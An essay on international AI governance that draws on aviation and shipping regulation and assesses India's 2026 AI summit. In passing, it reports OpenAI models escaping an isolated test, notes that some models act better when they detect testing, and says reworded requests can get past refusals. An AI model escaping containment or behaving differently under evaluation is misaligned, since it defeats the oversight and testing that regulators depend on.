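Scores can rise quickly when a government makes the effort. Nigeria's rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But in repeat audits over the previous decade, 39 states' scores fell while 50 rose. The auditors are also stretched. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audits and related activities in 2025 and seven others postponed. ICAO identified 2,862 failings that year and closed 985.

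Flying is nevertheless extremely safe. In 2025 airlines made 38 million flights and had four fatal accidents, which killed 387 people, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities*. Of those, 260 died in the crash of an Air India flight at Ahmedabad. ICAO gives its audits some of the credit for the long decline in fatal accidents, but aircraft and training improved over the same period, and nobody has separated the effects. A few manufacturers build most of the world's airliners under a few strong regulators, which evidently helps, because even a country with a weak regulator gets a well-tested aircraft.

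### Shipping: silence as consent

Governments adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London, is now responsible for the convention. According to the IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, the version in force today dates from 1974 and sets minimum standards for how owners build, equip and operate merchant ships.

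The 1974 version solved a problem that any AI treaty would face. Amendments to its predecessor took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them, and most governments never got round to it. The parties adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, and none of them ever came into force, as IMO's *Conventions* recounts. The drafters of the 1974 convention therefore reversed the default for technical rules. i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention* reproduces the procedure:

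1. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, with every party to SOLAS entitled to take part, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
2. Governments then have two years to object, or another period of at least one year that the committee sets.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.
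4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

Governments had until 1 July 2015 to object to one set of changes to the rules on life-saving equipment, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2016, according to a resolution published by the UK government (2020). The IMO reports that amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

A government that objects to a rule change is not bound by it, but other governments need not accept its ships' certificates on that point. New rules on ship structure normally apply only to ships built afterwards, so an old ship can sail for decades under old rules. The tonnage test also gives great weight to the countries with the largest registers. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity between them, though few of the owners live there.

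### Flags, surveyors and port inspectors

Three groups check that ships comply. The flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, issues its safety certificates and punishes offences on the high seas. Most flag states delegate the technical surveys to classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and write engineering rules for them. When the ship reaches a foreign port, local inspectors can board it and check its certificates. If they have "clear grounds" to think the ship does not match its papers, they can inspect it more thoroughly and keep it in port until the owner repairs it. IMO cannot enforce its conventions, although since 2016 all parties to SOLAS have had to undergo IMO audits.

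Port authorities share their results through regional agreements, including the Paris MoU for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo MOU for Asia and the Pacific. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*, Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, Naftemporiki's *The Greek flag maintained a strong quality profile* and U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) provide the figures for 2025:

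| Region | Inspections | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and the North Atlantic | 16,474 | 4.18% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 35,546 | 3.53% |
| United States | 8,999 | 0.85% |

The rates can't be compared fairly across regions, because each authority chooses which ships to inspect differently. They also don't show how many ships in the world fleet are unsafe, since inspectors target the ships most likely to break the rules. Minor faults are much more common than detentions. *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025* reports 23,230 inspections that found deficiencies, about two-thirds of the region's total. The Paris MoU's members also banned 19 ships from their ports.

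Inspectors at a ship's next port can look up its record, and a bad record leads to more inspections. Since January 2026 the Tokyo MOU has also published lists of the best- and worst-performing shipping companies. Governments could copy this system for AI without a treaty. The Tokyo MOU is itself a memorandum between maritime authorities, though they use it to coordinate powers that SOLAS and other treaties had already given them.

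### Flags of convenience and the 737 MAX

Shipowners can usually choose which country's flag to fly. Many choose a flag of convenience, from a country they have no other connection with, to save on taxes, wages or the cost of complying with strict rules. Several of these registers have good inspection records. But a government that earns fees from foreign shipowners has a reason not to annoy them, and so does a classification society, which owners pay to certify their ships. The tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta, broke up off Brittany in 1999 and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. French courts later convicted the classification society that had renewed its certificate. Such failures now seem exceptional, as IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* reports that few of the 31 societies with enough inspections to rank are in the lowest category.

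Some owners sail their ships under false flags. IMO's legal committee counted 529 ships falsely flying a country's flag in the year to April 2026, and criminals had misused the flags of nearly 40 states, according to Maritimafrica's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration*. Many of these ships carry oil in breach of sanctions. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* cites data from Windward, a maritime intelligence company, showing that 290 tankers broadcast fraudulent flags in early 2026 and that 88 percent of them had links to Western sanctions. The committee approved guidelines to help registries check applicants, but Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* points out that no binding international framework governs registration. The Paris MoU (2026) acknowledges that port inspections cannot deal with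 ships that deliberately avoid its members' ports.

Aviation's worst recent regulatory failure happened at the FAA, a regulator that others trusted. The FAA lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of its certification work. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing then made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA officials did not know about the change when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. A US House transportation committee investigation blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, and very weak oversight by the FAA.

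Other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's work, so its mistake spread to airlines around the world. But China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and India and the European Union followed a day later, before the FAA acted. European officials then did their own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. Recognition saves much duplicated work, but it is safe only if a few other regulators can repeat the work when they have doubts.

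Delegation is a particular danger for AI, because developers already run most of the safety tests on their own models and know them better than any official. A short-staffed regulator would be tempted to accept their results. Aviation regulators have delegated safety tasks for decades, yet ICAO found that a large minority still have no effective process for supervising the people who carry them out.

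### A body that certifies regulators

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, while national regulators would still certify companies and individual models.

The proposal relies on trade restrictions for enforcement. Member governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Applying both bans could be a condition of certification, so a government could not stay certified while trading freely with uncertified jurisdictions. The scheme borrows from ICAO, IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

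If the international body certified governments, it could be small, companies would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors, and each country could fit the rules to its own legal system. But the system would depend on the national regulator, as it did with the 737 MAX. The import ban also looks too broad to enforce. If an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to help design a car's brakes, no customs officer could tell by looking at the car. It would be easier to start with AI services themselves, because a government would at least know what it was trying to exclude.

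Governments have since built parts of this system but apparently not the organisation itself:

- **Common tests.** Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members have run joint tests in several languages to find out whether testers in different countries get comparable results. They have no power to license a model.
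- **Market access.** The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them, including by ordering a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The EU applies its own rules to foreign models and does not simply accept another country's certificate.
- **Rules at home.** California, where several of the leading developers are based, passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They do not need the state's approval before releasing a model.
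- **A new organisation.** China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims include coordinating rules, but an organisation based in one of the two leading AI powers may struggle to win the trust of the other.

Trager and colleagues leave the examination of AI developers to governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors for this work, with four levels of assurance ranging from a short review to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These auditors would play much the same role as classification societies, and would have the same conflict of interest if the companies chose and paid them.

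### One model goes abroad

Heron is an imaginary model from a company in California. In this example, the United States has dropped its objections to global governance and joined such a system. An American regulator first tests whether Heron will help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and checks how well the company protects the model's weights from theft. It then issues a certificate that names the version it tested and any limits on how the model may be used.

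India would recognise the certificate without repeating the tests. Heron would still have to follow India's other laws, including labelling realistic synthetic video, just as a foreign airline must obey Indian air traffic rules over India. But the regulator may have tested Heron's safeguards only in English. If the international minimum did not mention other languages, a rule modelled on Article 33 would oblige India to accept the certificate even though it contained no evidence of how Heron behaves in Telugu. To prevent this, India would need to get a language requirement into the standard while governments were drafting it.

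India might want more control if Heron can act as an agent, spending money or operating equipment without supervision. Aviation has a precedent in Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which forbids an aircraft to fly over another country without a pilot unless that country gives special permission. A similar clause for AI could let India accept Heron as a chatbot and still decide for itself whether Heron may run part of the electricity grid.

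Three months later the company updates the model. Requiring a new certificate for every change would soon give the regulator a backlog, but never requiring one would leave a certificate for a product that no longer existed. Aviation regulators review what has changed, which is how Boeing got the MAX approved as an amended version of a 1960s design. For Heron, a sensible rule would require new tests whenever an update added tools or raised its scores on dangerous tasks above an agreed level.

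The international body's auditors then visit the American regulator. They ask 200 questions, find 180 answers satisfactory and award a score of 90 percent. One of the 20 failures is that nobody checks whether the version on sale is the one the regulator tested, so the high score is falsely reassuring. ICAO allows for this problem by calculating a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. An AI audit would need one too, and governments should probably look at it first.

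If the regulator did not fix the problem, other members could stop recognising its certificates. Indian data centres would then have to stop running Heron, app stores would remove it, and ministries could not buy it. The company would lose a lot of money, and Indian businesses and patients who depended on Heron would suffer too. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded. Similarly, India could sustain a ban much more easily if people could switch to another certified model, so it has a safety reason as well as an industrial one to support its own developers.

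### Copies, secret use and chips

The refusal would come too late if the company had already published Heron's weights or thieves had stolen them, because nobody can recall the copies. An unsafe ship, by contrast, has to come into port to unload, which gives inspectors a chance to find it.

A company could also do damage without exporting anything, by using a powerful model only in its own laboratories, where a market ban would not affect it. Certifying finished products would not have prevented OpenAI's models from escaping their isolated test in July. An AI agreement would therefore have to cover training and internal use, whereas port inspectors can usually wait to check a ship until it arrives.

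Supporters of international rules reply that governments can control the hardware, even if not the files. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A few governments could therefore make access to new chips conditional on good regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing international monitoring of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips to stop developers from training dangerous models.

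This reply is strong for training new frontier models but weaker for existing ones, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and smugglers move chips. Politics may be as much of an obstacle as engineering. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries and allowed more to those that met security conditions. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

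Some ships evade the rules by sailing under false flags, and the shadow fleet that carries sanctioned goods now has more than 2,100 ships, according to Windward's data. Yet most world trade still travels on ships whose owners want access to ordinary ports. AI rules could similarly cover the companies that serve banks and hospitals while missing some criminals. Such partial coverage would help against ordinary accidents, but it would be poor protection against a model that could help one malicious user kill thousands of people.

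### Nobody knows how strong the hull should be

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that everyone can leave a full cabin within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Under SOLAS, a passenger ship must stay afloat after a specified amount of hull damage. Engineers agree on these tests because they understand how cabins and hulls fail, often from investigating disasters. AI researchers have no test of similar authority. A model that refuses a thousand dangerous requests may comply with the next one if the user words it differently. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

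This is a good reason not to begin with a certificate that declares a model "safe", but governments can agree on other duties before they agree on a measure of safety. Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the country where a serious accident occurs must investigate it and share the findings with the country that registered the aircraft. AI developers and their regulators could likewise investigate AI incidents and share what they find. The IMO has adopted "goal-based standards" for oil tankers and bulk carriers, which specify what a ship must withstand and leave designers some freedom over how to meet the requirement. An early AI standard might require a developer to show that it can shut a model down quickly, without prescribing the mechanism.

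Standard-setting would also have to be faster for AI. ICAO takes about two years to adopt one standard, while OpenAI released three successive flagship versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, between August and December 2025. The tacit acceptance procedure in SOLAS would help, but its minimum objection period of a year is too long for AI. Article 90 of the Chicago Convention is a better model because it sets no minimum waiting period once the ICAO Council has adopted a standard. Under a similar rule, a technical committee could update an AI treaty's annex every few months and issue temporary rules in an emergency.

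Exempting existing products from new rules would do less harm in AI than in shipping, because companies retire most commercial models within a few years, while a ship may stay in service for thirty. Models with published weights are the exception, since people can keep using them indefinitely.

### Armies, police forces and the two leading powers

The Chicago Convention does not apply to aircraft in military, customs or police service. Any major power would probably insist on a similar exemption before signing an AI treaty, and Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. But military and civilian uses are harder to separate in software. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell their models to the public. A developer could move its riskiest work under a military contract to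 avoid inspection.

The police exemption would matter more to many Indians. If an AI treaty copied it, the treaty would not cover the face recognition cameras that Delhi Police used at the summit, or most of the other surveillance that India's critics complain about. The Chicago Convention's drafters had less reason to worry about this, because the main risk from a badly run police aircraft is a crash. Governments could exempt weapons and intelligence work from an AI agreement but still include ordinary policing. India seems unlikely to accept this, given the broad exemptions in its own data law.

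An AI inspectorate could cover most of the frontier by watching perhaps a dozen companies, far fewer than the world's airlines. But nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese, so the two governments could wreck the system by staying out. If governments adopted the SOLAS rule on objections to amendments but replaced tonnage with computing power, a country with half the world's AI chips could block any amendment by itself. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the systems they tracked. A rule based only on the number of countries would avoid an American veto but give the United States little reason to join.

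India has no comparable control over chips, but it has one of the largest markets for AI, and importing countries can act together, as they have in shipping. In 1982, after a series of tanker disasters, 14 European maritime authorities set up the Paris MoU to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, without waiting for the flag states to improve. India hosts the secretariat of the Indian Ocean equivalent in Goa. It could agree with Brazil, Indonesia and other large importers of AI on a list of documents and test results that every foreign developer must supply, and they could share what their testers find. This would not require US agreement, but the importers would need domestic laws to back up their requests and enough engineers to understand the answers.

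## Was the summit a turning point?

Modi told radio listeners on 22 February 2026 that the New Delhi summit was the biggest AI summit ever and "a turning point" in how the world will use AI. It almost certainly was the biggest, but there is much less evidence that it changed how anyone uses AI. The summits had begun to move away from safety a year earlier, in Paris. Switzerland, the next host, has put safe use back among its priorities. By early December, the platforms that India promoted at the summit to help poorer countries had apparently not published any user figures.

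### A verdict after one day

The day after the exhibition closed, Modi said the summit "proved to be" a turning point, according to PMIndia's English text. It was too early to know whether he was right, because the change he described had not yet happened.

The government's printed edition of the broadcast, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Mann ki Baat* (2026), has "MANAV: India's AI Vision for Innovation" on its cover, with the five principles and Modi's words about the biggest summit. Modi had not mentioned MANAV on air, so the cover is misleading about what he said. Business Today's *Mann Ki Baat* (2026) made a more serious addition, reporting that the dairy exhibit showed AI "boosting productivity and rural incomes". Modi did not claim this, and nobody seems to have measured it.

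### Amul's assistant for dairy farmers

DeshGujarat's *Amul launches AI assistant ‘Sarlaben’ to support Gujarat dairy farmers* (2026) reported the launch of Amul's assistant, Sarlaben, on 11 February, five days before the summit opened. Sarlaben answers questions about cattle health, vaccination, feed, breeding and government subsidies. It draws on five decades of the cooperative's records, and a link to Amul's milk collection system lets it tailor advice to a farmer's own animals. According to AI News, the IT ministry and the EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit, backed the project.

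Farmers can speak to the assistant in Gujarati through an app or by calling from an ordinary phone. The phone line matters because most of Amul's farmers don't use smartphones, according to *How Amul is building a voice AI assistant for 3.6 million farmers*, a case study by Plivo, which handles the calls. CDO Magazine reports that farmers outside the cooperative can also get general advice. Plivo says Amul is expanding the service to 20 Indian languages.

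None of the published figures shows how many farmers use Amul's assistant. The app already had more than a million users when Amul added the assistant. Plivo's "Key Results" describe the cooperative rather than the assistant: 3.6 million farmers, 18,500 villages, 30 million cattle and over two billion milk transactions a year.

Amul is unusually well placed to find out whether the advice works. Its two billion transactions a year come to about 550 per farmer, so a change in milk deliveries would show up quickly. Plivo says Amul is starting to phone farmers to introduce them to the service. If Amul chose at random which villages to phone first, it could compare their deliveries with those from villages still waiting. It would also have to check a sample of the answers with vets, because bad advice about a sick buffalo can cost a family much of its income.

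### The *Sushruta Samhita* in four steps

The manuscript exhibit was BharatiyaGPT, which the company ImmverseAI develops mainly in Nagpur, according to The Hitavada's *ImmverseAI’s ‘BharatiyaGPT’ lauded by PM, 20 global leaders* (2026). Modi described four steps on the radio: image restoration, text recognition, reading by an avatar and translation. The recognition software can also handle handwriting, and the avatar can answer questions about the text.

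Each step passes its mistakes on to the next. The Hitavada gives no error rate, but if the software reads 98 percent of characters correctly, a page of 1,500 characters has 30 errors. In a medical text, one of them could change the name of a plant, and the avatar would read it out as fluently as the rest.

The *Sushruta Samhita* is convenient for a demonstration because developers can check the output against long-available printed editions and a full English translation from the early twentieth century. For the same reason, the exhibit adds little to what scholars already know about the book. The technology would be more valuable for manuscripts that nobody has edited. The Press Information Bureau's *Gyan Bharatam Mission* (2025), a note on the government's programme to preserve and digitise manuscripts, reports that more than 4.4 million have been documented so far and that the programme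 has a budget of ₹4.83 billion up to 2031. That is about ₹1,100 (roughly $12) per manuscript, far too little to pay experts to transcribe them all by hand.

Modi said that both exhibits greatly impressed foreign leaders. The Hitavada names Macron, Lula and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, among those who praised BharatiyaGPT. Guests seldom criticise what their host shows them, so an order would be better evidence than praise. No visiting government appears to have announced that it will use either product.

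### The biggest AI summit

Published attendance figures differ by a factor of two:

| Who gave the figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a former IT minister, on 18 February | Over 300,000 | Reported attendance up to then |
| Vinod Rai, a former auditor general of India, on 25 February | About 300,000 | Participants |
| Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, at the closing press conference | Over 500,000 | Visitors to the exhibition |
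| *Shaastra*, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Over 500,000 | Footfalls over six days |
| The IT ministry | About 600,000 | Attendees in person |

The attendance figures come from NewKerala (2026), Vinod Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026), Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) and Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public* (2026). They may be compatible, because "footfalls" normally means entries, so someone who came on three days counts three times. If the average visitor came twice, 600,000 entries would be 300,000 people, which is closer to the 250,000 or more registrations that The Quint's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises Following Criticism of AI Summit Chaos* reports.

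Even the lowest figure is far above the "few thousands" that Chandrasekhar gives for other summits, but the events were of different kinds. Bletchley Park admitted only invited guests, while New Delhi combined a diplomatic meeting with a free public exhibition and drew high school students as well as ministers, according to New India Abroad's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Diplomatic attendance was large, but not uniquely so. News On AIR (2026) reported that India's foreign ministry counted 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial delegations and 100 countries. The Paris summit had also drawn participants from more than 100 countries.

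Vaishnaw apologised after overcrowding, long queues and sudden security clearances on the first day, though *Shaastra* found that some order had returned by the second. Diplo's *The MANAV manifesto*, an essay otherwise warm about Modi's principles, records that the registration system crashed, that some stalls took only cash, and that a university presented a Chinese-made robot dog as its own work. The cash-only stalls were awkward at a summit that promoted India's digital payments.

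### The agenda before and after New Delhi

A turning point in the agenda should show up in what governments discuss and sign. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted how often each summit's declaration refers to AI safety:

| Summit | Endorsers | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
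| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 |

The New Delhi row uses the foreign ministry's list of endorsers. The Seoul row counts the ten countries named in the essay, although the essay gives the total as nine.

The largest drop came in Paris. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of that summit, and in June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute and gave it a more business-friendly purpose. New Delhi therefore continued a change that was well under way. It did achieve wider agreement, since Britain and the United States had both refused to sign in Paris.

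Nidhi Singh, one of the Carnegie essayists, expects the new focus on development to be "difficult to walk back" when the series moves to Switzerland. The Swiss plans support this only in part. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. One of its two priorities is AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", which is similar to New Delhi's focus on development. The other is trustworthy, responsible and safe use, which returns to the concerns of the earlier summits.

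The Swiss also plan a different sort of event. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or political outcomes (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the summit. Governments, companies and civil society groups can join events beforehand, and an early consultation drew 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

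Tejas Bharadwaj, another Carnegie essayist, suggests that Geneva should discuss an institution like CERN to audit AI models independently for countries and startups that cannot afford to do it themselves. Gianotti would be an obvious person to ask about this, but the Swiss announcements do not mention such a plan. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research group, says in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) that New Delhi created no means of enforcement, and calls for measurable indicators and transparency protocols to follow.

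India's interest in development has spread more than its vocabulary has. Neither Swiss announcement mentions MANAV. Even in India, none of the twelve documents in *Key Outcomes*, IndiaAI's official list of what the summit produced, has the acronym in its title. The Pioneer's *MANAV*, an admiring opinion article, says that policymakers from several regions are already studying India's frameworks as templates, but does not name any of them.

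### The voluntary platforms, ten months later

Modi's claim about how the world will use AI depends most on what happens in poorer countries, where the summit's organisers hoped to make the biggest difference. The Declaration took note of several voluntary projects. Two are online collections that are easy to confuse because both have "Commons" in their names.

The Global AI Impact Commons collects accounts of AI systems that have already helped people. Each entry follows a standard format that covers the results, the partners, and the money, staff and technology another country would need. One entry describes Adalat AI, which Indian courts use and courts in Africa are piloting. Singh and her colleague Shruti Mittal think it suits African countries that share India's common law tradition, partly because it needs few resources. Carnegie India helped build the collection, so Singh and Mittal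 are not neutral, but they acknowledge that it needs a permanent institution, steady funding and regular updates, and that it should also include failures.

The collection would be much more useful if it included failures. If ten countries tried a crop-advice app and it worked in only one, a collection of successes would list only that country's result, and a minister in an eleventh country could easily conclude that the app usually works.

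According to Varsha Radhakrishnan's *India AI Summit* (2026), the Trusted AI Commons, the planned collection of testing tools, is to have a small secretariat in India and a steering group that meets twice a year. By the end of February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed it, including Brazil, Nigeria and Britain but not the United States. Developers had until 31 March to submit open-source tools.

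The first collection had entries by April, but it is unclear whether the second had opened to users by early December. Neither seems to have published a count of the governments that have used it or an example of someone adopting an AI system because of it.

India's record with similar projects gives some reason for doubt. India launched a repository of digital public infrastructure projects during its G20 presidency and has promoted a cybersecurity portal at the UN. In *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, Basu (2026) calls the results so far relatively modest. He thinks India likes such repositories because they strengthen its standing in the Global South without forcing it to take sides between Washington, Brussels, Moscow and Beijing. That would also explain why India put far more work into these platforms than into Modi's compact, which would have required it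 to take a position.

Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published usage studies in 2025, so the first promise required little new work from them. Better testing in languages such as Odia or Yoruba would be more useful to the people Modi talked about, and outsiders could check whether each company publishes results. Mishra (2026), in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, notes criticism that the commitments do too little about child safety and national security.

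Some international work has continued in India. In October, New Delhi hosted a workshop of the AI for Good Lab, in which India is one of ten pilot countries, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Participants discussed how to test AI systems for fairness, robustness and safety before deploying them widely. But the workshop is weak evidence that the summit had an effect, because ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, organised it with India's telecoms department.

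### The case for the summit

Vinod Rai, whose essay is subtitled "A Technological Turning Point", comes closest to Modi's view. He argues that India widened a debate about the risks of advanced models to include development, brought rich and poor countries together, attracted investment and showed that it could build its own models. But his conclusion is narrower than Modi's. He writes that the summit may well be remembered as a "strategic inflection point" in India's own technological development, and that its results could bring about a new phase of economic and social change if India keeps up its policies, investment, training and ethical oversight.

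Nidhi Singh makes a stronger diplomatic argument, that the endorsements prove a country of the Global South can set the terms of a major technology conference and still win broad support. India did get governments to spend a week on languages, skills, energy and access to computing, which earlier summits had treated as secondary. But support was broad partly because the Declaration required so little. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026) makes the favourable case more boldly. It appeared in the United Arab Emirates, which will host the summit in 2028 and has its own reasons to want the series to matter.

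### Spectacle, civil society and sovereignty

Critics object to who ran the summit as well as to what it produced. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, reports an analysis of the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40 percent of them, and multinational companies and industry associations about 35 percent. Chief executives had a round table and a place among heads of state at the leaders' plenary, while trade unions and human rights groups had no forum of similar rank. Gupta concludes that this let companies negotiate their own rules on a par with governments.

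Gupta wrote the day before the summit opened, so his figures describe the programme, not what people said. The remaining quarter is still about 200 events, and campaigners did speak at the summit. Governments also have good reason to talk to the companies that build AI. Gupta's point about rank is harder to answer, because free entry to the exhibition gives students no more say over the rules. Radhakrishnan adds that the official agenda hardly touched on competition. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was one of the few organisations to hold a panel on it, although Modi had just told the summit that AI must not be a monopoly.

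The AI Now Institute concluded afterwards that the summit had put spectacle ahead of meaningful impact and that its commitments were vague. But it sees a "narrow opening" in the language of impact, because when a government justifies AI by its benefits to farmers, people have grounds to ask for evidence.

During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure supplies of the minerals and chips that AI needs and to reduce dependence on China. Mishra considers this a blow to India's talk of data sovereignty. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, see it as part of a pattern in which countries of the Global South offer their resources and populations to help others expand AI. Joining is easier to defend if sovereignty means national capacity, since India cannot yet make advanced AI chips and needs reliable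 suppliers, but it does nothing for a person's rights over data.

Mishra also contrasts India with Brazil, which signed a joint agreement with India at the summit. Brazil wants AI rules that protect people's rights and place clearer duties on large technology companies, while India mainly wanted those companies to invest. He accepts that India has to work with many partners, but thinks it missed a chance to build an alliance of poorer countries that could bargain with Washington.
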